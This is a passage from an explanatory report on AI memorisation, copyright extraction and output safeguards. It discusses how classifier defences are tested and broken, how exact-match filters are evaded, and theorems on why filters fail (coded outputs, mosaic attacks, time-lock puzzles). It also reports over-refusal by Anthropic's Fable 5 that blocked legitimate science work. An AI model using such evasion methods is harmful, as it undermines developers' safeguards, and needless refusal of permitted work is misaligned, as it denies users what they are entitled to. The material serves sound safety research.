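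The works also probably differ in how often they have been copied. OpenAI says that duplication is one of the biggest causes of memorisation, because a model trained on the same passage hundreds of times treats it like a common phrase. People quote and copy Harry Potter all over the internet, whereas two-thirds of the New York Times articles in the case appeared before 1981, including a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.

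OpenAI says the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract the articles, including on versions of its models that the public cannot use. They recovered some text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those. If the articles were of similar length, they recovered at most about 0.1% of the total text. Ordinary news articles are evidently harder to extract from these models than famous novels.

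The two kinds of evidence are also useful for different legal questions. Chat logs are the better guide to harm under the fourth fair use factor, because a copy of an article can replace the original only for readers who receive it. They also help show how many infringing answers a company has given. Extraction tests are better evidence of whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book and whether a developer's guardrails are effective. The Copyright Office takes guardrails into account only if they are effective.

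Extraction alone does not prove that anyone would use a chatbot instead of buying the book. Cooper warns that a finding about memorisation, extraction or market substitution does not establish either of the others. Few people would make 258 jailbreak attempts and pay about $120 for a slightly flawed copy of a children's novel. Gemini's cost of $2.44 would deter fewer people, but its near-exact text was missing about a quarter of the book.

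Neither kind of evidence settles whether a company was entitled to copy the works for training. In their October brief, summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles for much the same purpose as the originals, and that its own experts admit it did not need them.

### The comparison with Google Books

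OpenAI has argued to the court that the 4.4% the publishers' experts obtained is "substantially lower" than the 16% from the authors' snippet test in the Google Books case. But 16% was an upper limit that no book in the Google test reached, while 4.4% is an average across many articles, some of which could have come out almost whole. The comparison would be fairer if OpenAI gave the highest figure for any single article.

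Percentages also don't distinguish scattered fragments from continuous text. Google's snippets averaged about 50 words in one of the authors' samples, and they came out of order. In the OpenAI case, the longest passage the authors' expert extracted was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI describes this as only 0.62% of the book, but it is about six continuous pages.

The effort needed to extract the text supports OpenAI's case. The authors' expert needed more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage from one of the books and told it to continue. Someone using this method would already need a copy of the book, like the "attacker" with a printed copy whom Judge Chin imagined in the Google case.

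That defence does not apply to the Harry Potter results from Gemini and Grok. Extracting more than 70% of the novel in reading order took only the book's opening and a few dozen to a few hundred requests, which a program could send automatically. The Second Circuit had left open whether it would accept even 16% in a coherent block. Gemini's longest single block of Harry Potter was about 11% of the novel.

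## How well do restrictions on dangerous outputs withstand attack?

Dangerous knowledge has no fixed wording that a text filter could match, so developers rely on classifiers to block it. Given enough time, expert testers have broken most of the systems they have reported on. The best defended systems now take them hours or days to break, while some others still take only minutes.

Most of the figures come from developers who tested their own products. The main outside source is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks AI systems with the developers' cooperation.

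### How a classifier safeguard works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a design that Anthropic developed to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers build it in four steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow an explanation of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.
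2. A language model with no training in refusing requests writes sample questions and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Software translates and rewords the samples and recasts some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary requests look like.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the collection. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it.

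After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates at the end of the first four sentences are 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.86. The user sees three sentences and at most part of the fourth. The system cannot take back what it has shown, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early. It also has to avoid brief false alarms, because one estimate above the threshold ends the answer even if the rest would have been harmless.

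When a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule, generate new samples and retrain, which is much quicker than collecting real examples of people asking for weapons.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known results come from different ones.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack the first system, a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of their questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on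 more than five.

The researchers traced one reported attack that appeared completely successful to a software error in the deployment. The classifier itself had worked. An attacker can exploit either kind of failure, so testing only the classifier can miss failures that matter.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for any commercial product. The 3,000 hours of red teaming therefore tested an extremely strict classifier and provide little evidence about how well a usable one would withstand attack.

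The second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers did not pay people to attack it for the paper. They generated jailbreak prompts automatically and counted how many worked. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives the main results:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
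| Refusals in ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader set of weapons rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so covering more subjects evidently increases refusals.

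In February 2025, Anthropic put a classifier-protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, all after the first five days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

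Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a criminal group or a hostile government could spend much longer than a week on an attack.

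The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the earlier test had counted only universal jailbreaks, since one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they are mainly worried about novices, who need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is

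0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

This reasoning is much weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, because a partial jailbreak may supply the one answer they need. The calculation also assumes that an attacker cannot fill the gaps from textbooks or another chatbot.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

In the automated test, no single method got answers to all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers would stop universal jailbreaks. But in the public challenge, which tested the same kind of defence, a participant found a universal jailbreak within a week of the opening.

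Adaptive attackers, who study a particular defence and change their methods until something works, have beaten many published defences that looked strong on fixed tests. In a fixed test, the testers write a set of attack prompts in advance, run each one once, and report the share that succeeded. A real attacker drops prompts that fail, varies those that nearly work, and keeps using those that succeed.

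The average success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. At 4.4%, about 440 of every 10,000 prompts get through, and an attacker needs only one that answers his question. A prompt that the classifier recognises will probably fail again, so each attempt does not have a separate 4.4% chance of success. The successes may also be concentrated on a few easy questions. This uncertainty is a reason not to read "over 95% blocked" as "safe 95% of the time".

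Fixed tests also tend to contain attacks that the defender already knows about, and the defender has usually trained the classifier on those attacks or similar ones. Sharma and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing on attacks that used methods absent from the training data. This is a better test, but most of those attacks did not come from probing the finished system and learning from its mistakes.

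Fixed tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a system, since both get the same prompts. They are easy to repeat, so a developer can run one after every update to check that an old weakness has not returned.

### The January 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the 2025 design. One weakness was that the output classifier evaluated only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

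The exchange classifier was more robust but cost about 50% more to run than the pair. To save money, the researchers split the work into two stages. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the main model has already produced while writing. The probe costs almost nothing to run. If the score is high, the system sends the exchange to a full classifier and combines the two scores. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

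Paid testers tried to make each design answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Rate per million queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of classifiers (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
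| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took them 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

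The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the older classifiers added roughly 24% to the computation needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add less than 1%. The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. That is better evidence of progress, though the researchers also changed the questions and the rewards during testing.

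Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their own figure for the older pair, 0.073%, is a fairer baseline, and the reduction from it is about a third.

A footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier design, using substantial effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme did. The programme's hundreds of thousands of failed queries therefore showed only that those particular testers, with those incentives, had not found one. The final design could also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed.

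Breaking a safeguard doesn't always give an attacker the model's full abilities. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other, so an attacker would have received much less competent advice. But the large gap between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's abilities less, as the researchers warn.

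### How long the UK government's experts needed

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers systems released up to October of that year. The Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered prohibited requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

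The effort needed to get past the restrictions varied widely. For one leading system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse that was already public. For another, released six months later, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute attributes this roughly fortyfold increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers. It expects that a novice would take far longer.

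The fortyfold figure compares two systems, and the Institute did not find that safeguards in general had improved that much. Some equally recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks. Biological misuse was among the best defended subjects. The experts often found it much easier to get prohibited answers on other subjects from the same model, partly because a company may build a classifier for one subject and rely on refusal training for the others. Even within a well-defended subject, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

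Open-weight models were especially easy to attack. People can run them without classifiers and cheaply train away their refusals, and the developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

A model's capability seems to matter far less to its resistance to attack than how much work the developer put into its defences. The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

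### Safeguards on the 2026 models

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is available only to approved organisations, while Fable is available to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason the company can offer it to all users. This is a clear example of a conditional claim, since the company says that Mythos should not be on general sale.

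The claim was soon challenged. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July.

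According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Because the company trained the classifier to recognise this technique, the result is good evidence that the repair worked but very weak evidence that the classifier would block a new technique.

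Anthropic also argued that the bypass was minor because several less capable models could find the same software flaws, so an attacker would have gained little. It later drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks based on this idea. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond their existing tools, works on more kinds of task, needs less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier for others to find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

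The scale gives companies and governments a common vocabulary, which they evidently lacked in June. It also lets developers report jailbreaks by severity. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had not found evidence of a critical jailbreak, the top level of the scale. That statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

OpenAI has concentrated on training the model itself to refuse. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is nevertheless one of the two systems for which the AI Security Leaderboard found no universal jailbreak. The results are compatible because OpenAI also places classifiers around the model, and because a prompt that works once need not work across a whole subject. OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier tests and with new rounds of automated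 attacks, which are closer to what an adaptive attacker does.

The same leaderboard's testers, who are outside Google, estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a few hundred dollars, so the differences between developers that the AI Security Institute saw in 2025 had not disappeared.

### What false refusals cost

Anthropic's January 2026 system refused 0.05% of real traffic. If it refused harmless requests at that rate, then out of 100 million of them it would block

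100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000.

The true number would probably be lower, because some of the traffic it refused may really have been dangerous.

A developer can catch more dangerous requests by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks. Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests arrive along with the 100 million harmless ones, and the developer is comparing two settings. The catch rates and the stricter setting's refusal rate are invented for illustration.

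| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 950 | 990 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50,000 (0.05%) | 500,000 (0.5%) |

The stricter setting stops 40 more dangerous requests but refuses 450,000 more harmless ones, or 11,250 for each additional dangerous request stopped. No developer would accept that ratio to protect song lyrics, but it could be worth accepting if one of the 40 might supply a missing step in a plan to start an epidemic. Even at the current threshold, about 98% of the people the system refuses have done nothing wrong, because dangerous requests are so rare.

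The average also doesn't show which users are affected most. If one request in a hundred concerns biology or chemistry, and all 50,000 mistakes occur on those requests, the system will refuse one in twenty of the questions scientists ask in those fields.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a policy it calls a safety margin. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures, moving it from second place to 94th.

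Anthropic said it had expected to frustrate legitimate biologists and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. To reduce the frustration, it passed blocked requests to a less capable model, so users usually got some answer. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large within two months suggests that most of the original blocks prevented no harm, unless Anthropic also decided to accept more risk.

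A developer can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake by building a better classifier or training the model better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. But even with the best system it can build, the developer has to choose a threshold, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

### What a higher cost of attack is worth

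All these tests measure the effort needed to break a system. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that effort. For example, someone as skilled as the AI Security Institute's experts could break the better defended of its two test systems in a little over seven hours. An unsuccessful search for a jailbreak sets only a rough lower limit, and only for people with similar skills and tools. No number of failed attempts can show that a jailbreak doesn't exist.

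Seven hours of expert work would discourage a curious teenager, but not an intelligence agency. For people in between, much depends on whether they have to do the work themselves. Finding a universal jailbreak takes a lot of work, but once someone posts it online, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer repairs the weakness. A system that takes 30 hours to break and a day to repair may therefore be safer than one that takes 100 hours to break and stays broken for months. Developers who base a safety argument on how long their system takes to break also need to show how quickly they would notice an attack and respond.

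The AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It thinks strong defences on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available at low cost. During this delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the same ability to fix software or prepare for outbreaks. The delay will end even if nobody breaks the safeguards, because the cost of building an equally capable model keeps falling and some of the developers who build one will protect it badly or release its weights.

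## Can any output filter be proved secure?

Unlike a test, a proof that a filter works would cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Proofs are easy for a narrow enough task. For example, a program that checks every answer against a list of forbidden strings will never release a string on the list. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a filter that judges what an answer means, and several theorems limit what such a filter could achieve. A more hopeful line of work on copyright limits how likely a system is to produce copied text, instead of trying to recognise it.

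### Permitted answers that reveal a forbidden one

The problem is older than language models. A statistical database holds confidential records but answers only questions about groups, such as a group's total salary. To protect individuals, its designers may make it refuse questions about very small groups.

Suppose a company has three employees, and its database refuses to total the salaries of fewer than two people. Someone asks three permitted questions:

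| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | $90,000 |
| Ben and Cara | $110,000 |
| Ann and Cara | $100,000 |

Each person's salary is included in two of the totals, so the totals add up to twice the payroll. Half of $300,000 is $150,000, and subtracting Ben and Cara's $110,000 leaves $40,000 for Ann. The totals therefore reveal Ann's salary, even though the database followed its rule for each one.

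The designers could also refuse questions about very large groups, since the total for everyone minus the total for everyone except Ann gives the same result. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this is not enough. In its example, a database of 12 university employees answers only questions about groups of two to ten. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total, so Dodd earns $15,000.

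That method requires some knowledge of Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a general method, which uses one medium-sized group to work out any total the database withholds. In this example, the seven men can serve as that group. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. Adding those two totals counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the whole payroll of $194,000 leaves Dodd's salary of $15,000. The researchers concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not secure its records.

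Designers can instead add random errors to the answers. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a database in which each person's record is a secret 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain disease. They proved that someone who asks for enough approximate counts can reconstruct almost all the records, unless the errors are at least roughly the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people, that is an error of around 100, which hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an article on a data privacy website, this result led directly to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system reveals.

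These results assume that the questioner can choose many questions and that the records stay the same. They do not apply directly to chatbots, which do not return exact totals from a fixed table. But a filter that checks each answer separately has the same basic weakness, because a user can combine the answers.

Google's snippet limits held up better because a permanently withheld snippet was not part of anything Google displayed, so no combination of results could reveal it. Ann's salary, by contrast, was part of the totals that the database released. Technical knowledge in a chatbot is more like the salary. The same chemistry fact may be relevant to many harmless questions, so refusing to answer one question does not keep the fact out of other answers.

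Some database companies have dealt with this by fixing weaknesses as they learn of them. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes Diffix, a product that lets customers query confidential data through a protective layer. Its developer, Aircloak, built defences against known attacks and paid outsiders to find new ones. The outsiders found several, and Aircloak fixed the weaknesses behind them. AI developers handle jailbreaks in much the same way.

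### Exact matches and close variants

A text-matching filter can block every match it is designed to catch and still let copied text through. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), using a filter that works one token at a time. If the model's next token would complete a ten-token sequence on the filter's list, the filter blocks that token and the model chooses another.

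Suppose a model has memorised a passage of 100 tokens. The filter forces it to change the tenth token, but the model may then return to the memorised text until the filter intervenes again at the twentieth, and so on. The result contains no forbidden run, yet 90 of its 100 tokens match the original. Under near-verbatim recall, the measure that Ahmed and colleagues used for books, a long passage of this kind would count as almost continuous copying.

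In the experiments, models evaded the filter without being asked to, by misspelling a word, changing the spacing or writing "&" for "and". The researchers also tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Copilot did not complete a well-known function in its original form, but it supplied the function when the prompt used a slightly different style, such as French variable names.

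The filter still made the output much less similar to the original, even for larger models and for passages that were common in the training data. The researchers therefore call such defences necessary but not sufficient. Their findings do not show how often ordinary users receive near copies, or that a court would consider each one an infringement. A filter that ends the answer at the first match prevents the model from changing a word and continuing, though it would still miss text that the model had altered from the start.

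The obvious remedy is to block near matches too, but someone has to decide how similar the text must be to count as a match. Ippolito and colleagues chose a threshold by looking at examples. They counted up to twice as much memorisation with it as earlier researchers had found with exact matching, but warned that it could both miss copies and flag text that was not copied. Programmers and novelists also differ on what counts as a copy, so one threshold will not suit every kind of text.

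Exact matching works much better for a password than for a novel, because one wrong character usually makes a password useless, whereas a copy of a novel with one wrong word per line still contains most of the book. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter checking answers for a fixed list of secrets leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, although every other defence in the test eventually failed. No prompt can change what such a filter blocks, because it only compares strings. But it would miss a password that the model had encoded.

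### Judging an answer by its meaning

Codes are central to a broader argument in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper distinguishes filters that look for particular strings from filters that judge meaning, as the classifiers against weapons misuse do. It gives three reasons why the second kind cannot be completely reliable.

A filter may need to decide whether a program is malicious. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real machines. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter that blocked every program it could not verify could still be safe, but it would block a great many harmless ones.

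A filter that blocks a text because of its meaning should also block that text when it is written in any code the user can read. But any harmless sentence can stand for something harmful in some code. Without information about which codes the user can read, the filter would therefore have to block everything or nothing.

This argument assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user specifies. Models in 2023 often made mistakes at such tasks, but the researchers expected tools to help, and the assumption is easier to accept now. The argument also assumes that the user might have any possible code, which is harder to accept. A code that turns a weather report into the instructions for a weapon has to contain the instructions, so anyone who has the code does not need the chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the answer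 in advance. Text in such a code often looks strange, and a filter can block strange text, though this causes some false refusals.

The theorem also concerns filters that read only the answer. It does not strictly cover a filter that reads both the answer and the user's request, which may reveal the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both, so this proof does not show that it is insecure.

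A harmful program may consist of parts that each have ordinary uses. If a user asks for the parts in separate conversations and assembles them later, each answer can be acceptable on its own. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack and compare it to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots poison someone by each performing an apparently innocent action.

Even if a filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a model that followed instructions perfectly could use them as 1 and 0 to release any text one digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 answers, so a cap on requests would make this very slow. An input filter might also detect the request. The example mainly proves that checking answers one at a time cannot give a complete guarantee.

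The mosaic argument is weaker when it is hard to know how to put the pieces together. A chatbot that will print any letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, released all the pieces of every dangerous document, but only someone who already knows the document can arrange them. The risk is greatest when the pieces are hard to get and easy to assemble.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls and monitoring as well as better classifiers. They also describe a system that could in principle be fully verified, because it accepts only approved prompts and gives only approved answers. It would amount to a large lookup table, with little of what makes a language model useful.

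### Filters weaker than the model

Developers want filters to be cheap to run, so they usually make them much smaller than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that in some cases the resulting difference in computing power is enough to defeat a filter on prompts.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind requires the solver to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by another number, and repeat this many times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding computers does not help. The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut because she knows the prime factors of the divisor. If the puzzle takes a billion steps, a filter limited to a million will not solve it.

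The proof describes an attacker who locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt by encoding it in arbitrary choices between equally good words. Any filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The model has enough time, so it recovers the request and carries it out.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

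- time-lock puzzles really are slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved;
- the filter has much less computing time than the model;
- the filter cannot examine the model's internal workings;
- the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this, but they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that *some* models cannot be filtered this way, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. The theorem is most worrying for a company that puts a filter around a model from a supplier it does not trust, because the supplier could have built in such behaviour. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that looked artificial have caused real losses before. In 2016, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

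Two further theorems drop the assumption that the filter is weak and apply to any filter that cannot break standard cryptography. However, they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, using a secret or public key.

Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In the proof, the harm is hidden in a puzzle that takes so long to solve that no reader could practically solve it either, and the answers are harmful only because the proof defines them that way. The theorem is therefore a poor model of a recipe for nerve gas, which is dangerous because people can read it. It better fits advice whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. Ball and colleagues say that an output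 filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) repeats the point in restating their theorem.

"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. These conclusions go further than the paper's theorems, which concern specially constructed models. The theorems' assumption that the filter has less computing power than the model does fit current practice well, since Anthropic's latest classifiers do far less computation than the model they guard. The probe that works alongside those classifiers uses the model's internal calculations, and none of the theorems rules out that kind of safeguard.

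### Near access-freeness

Two poets who independently write the same poem have not infringed each other's copyright, because neither copied the other. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this idea to define a guarantee called near access-freeness, which compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular work. If the real model is only slightly more likely than the safe one to produce the work, access made little difference.

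The size of the permitted difference is a number *k*, measured in bits. For every prompt and every possible output, the guarantee requires that

probability under the real model ≤ 2ᵏ × probability under the safe model.

If *k* is 0, the real model is no more likely than the safe one to produce any given output. Each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio, so 20 bits allow a ratio of about a million. Suppose the safe model has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of producing a certain passage by chance. With *k* = 20, the real model's probability is at most

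2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰,

or less than one in a trillion trillion. Access to the work has made the passage up to a million times more likely, but it will still practically never appear.

One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For each possible output, the combined system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to one. Suppose the first model outputs a memorised poem half the time, and the second, which was not trained on the poem, would output it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the two models' probabilities are otherwise close enough that scaling only doubles the lower values, the combined system outputs the poem with probability 2⁻⁹⁹.

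Vyas and colleagues tried a related method on a small image generator that had memorised two pictures. The method discards any image that the full model is far more likely to produce than the safe models are. Neither picture appeared in 2,000 images from the protected system, and the method discarded only 3.5% of the generator's images. The guarantee's *k* was large, at about 501, but the researchers estimated that a safe model would produce a particular image with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound for the protected system was still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

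The guarantee assumes that the safe model had no access to the work. Quotations, fan sites and pirated copies can put the same passage in both halves of the data, so both models may have memorised it. The guarantee also covers only outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that their protected model may contain a full description of its training data, so their method would not be a defence against a claim like GEMA's that the weights are a copy.

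### Many questions and badly matched models

The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so it weakens when a user collects pieces of a work from several answers. Each answer can use up the full allowance of *k* bits. Suppose the safe model has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing all the pieces of a passage, and *k* is again 20:

| Answers that contain the pieces | Total allowance | Upper limit on the probability of getting them all |
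|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| 2 | 40 bits | 2⁻⁶⁰ |
| 3 | 60 bits | 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| 4 | 80 bits | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million |
| 5 | 100 bits | 1, so no protection |

Asking for the whole passage repeatedly is much less effective. After a million attempts, the chance that any one answer contained the whole passage is at most about 2⁻⁶⁰. The danger comes from combining answers, as in the salary database.

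The table shows what the guarantee permits, and an actual model might leak much less. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that the worst case can happen. It constructs models that satisfy the definition for any fixed *k*, however small, and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set from enough answers.

Cohen also showed that combining two models can fail with a single prompt. Suppose a user describes a book's ideas without quoting it. The first model recites the book with certainty, giving every other output a probability of zero, while the second gives the book a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The combined system takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, so only the book stays above zero. Scaling the probabilities to sum to one then makes the system recite the book every time. The mathematics is still correct, but *k* is now 100 and the guarantee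 is worthless. Cohen's example depends on an artificial training method that stores books under descriptions of their ideas, and he accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

Because a per-token allowance adds up over a long text, researchers in 2026 have worked on guarantees for a whole answer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a stronger model that may have memorised protected text with a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text, and limits how far the complete output can depart from the safe model's. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) analyses a simpler method, in which a safe model writes several drafts and any rule can be used to pick the best. With 64 drafts, a given passage is at most 64 times as likely to appear among them as in a single draft. Since 64 is 2⁶, *k* is 6 for an answer of any length. But every word comes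 from the safe model, so the answer can be no better than the best of its drafts. With either method, combining separate answers remains a problem.

### Is this what copyright means by copying?

Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that near access-freeness gets the law wrong. In a passage Cohen quotes, they say that a defendant who copied a work from the plaintiff cannot escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. If a safe model can recite a song because its training data included the lyrics from a fan site, comparing the real model with it makes the real model appear non-infringing, even though both have copied the song.

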